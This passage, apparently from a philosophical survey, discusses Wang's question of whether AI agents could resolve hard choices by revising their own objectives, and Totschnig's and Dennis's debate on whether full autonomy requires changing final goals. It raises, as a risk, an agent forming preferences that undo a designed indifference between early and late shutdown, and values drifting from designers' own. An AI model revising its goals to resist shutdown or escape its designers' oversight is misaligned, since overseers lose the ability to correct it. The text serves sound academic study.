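Wang asks whether an AI agent could resolve a hard choice by reconsidering its objectives. He counts a hard choice as resolved only if the agent forms a preference it lacked by deliberating, without learning new facts about the options. Sartre's student might do this by thinking about what kind of person he wants to be. If he tossed a coin, he would choose without forming a preference. By this standard, the committee that fills its gaps by lottery does not resolve its hard choices.

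Current AI agents cannot reconsider their goals in this way, which Wang calls the Resolution Problem. Some programs can modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but only under learning rules that people designed for their own purposes. Wang treats it as fact that no known technology goes further, but acknowledges that this is hard to prove. It is also unclear how much dependence on human-designed rules separates programs from people, who did not choose the upbringing and biology that shape how they reconsider their goals. Wang answers that upbringing and biology usually don't serve a higher authority's purposes.

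He is undecided about whether anyone should try to solve the problem. An agent that can change its objectives might adopt ones that conflict with ours, and its decisions would be harder to explain. People may also want to reserve some value judgements for themselves. But some choices may be too fast or too frequent to refer to a person and too important to settle at random. Wang adds that we can hold an AI agent accountable for a hard choice only if the choice comes from its own deliberation. However, an agent that could resolve any gap could also resolve the one that Thornley wants to preserve between an early shutdown and a late one.

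The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig goes further. As Dennis describes his view, an AI system with a fixed final goal is not fully autonomous, and a fully autonomous one would change its goals, guided by its values. He concludes that people cannot make a superintelligent system safe just by giving it the right goal. One of his examples is Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that tries to make as many paper clips as possible. Totschnig finds it hard to believe that something so intelligent could never rethink what a paper clip is or what it is for. Dennis also finds this hard to imagine, but she does not take that as proof that such a machine cannot exist.

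Dennis also doubts that autonomy requires changing one's final goal. A system with the fixed aim of serving humanity could switch from making paper clips to making something else once the world had enough of them. Totschnig would presumably say that the system is still bound by its fixed aim, but Dennis replies that many people would call it fully autonomous. She adds that in some branches of AI, a goal is a state of the world that the system either has or has not achieved, so "enough paper clips" is an ordinary goal and the system can move on when it reaches it.

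How much this reassures us depends on where the values come from. If designers can supply values that the system cannot alter, they may be able to let it revise its lesser goals freely. Dennis notes that in existing systems, values mostly rule out certain actions and do not yet generate new goals. If a system worked out its values for itself, or could change them later, its designers would have to keep checking whether those values still matched their own.
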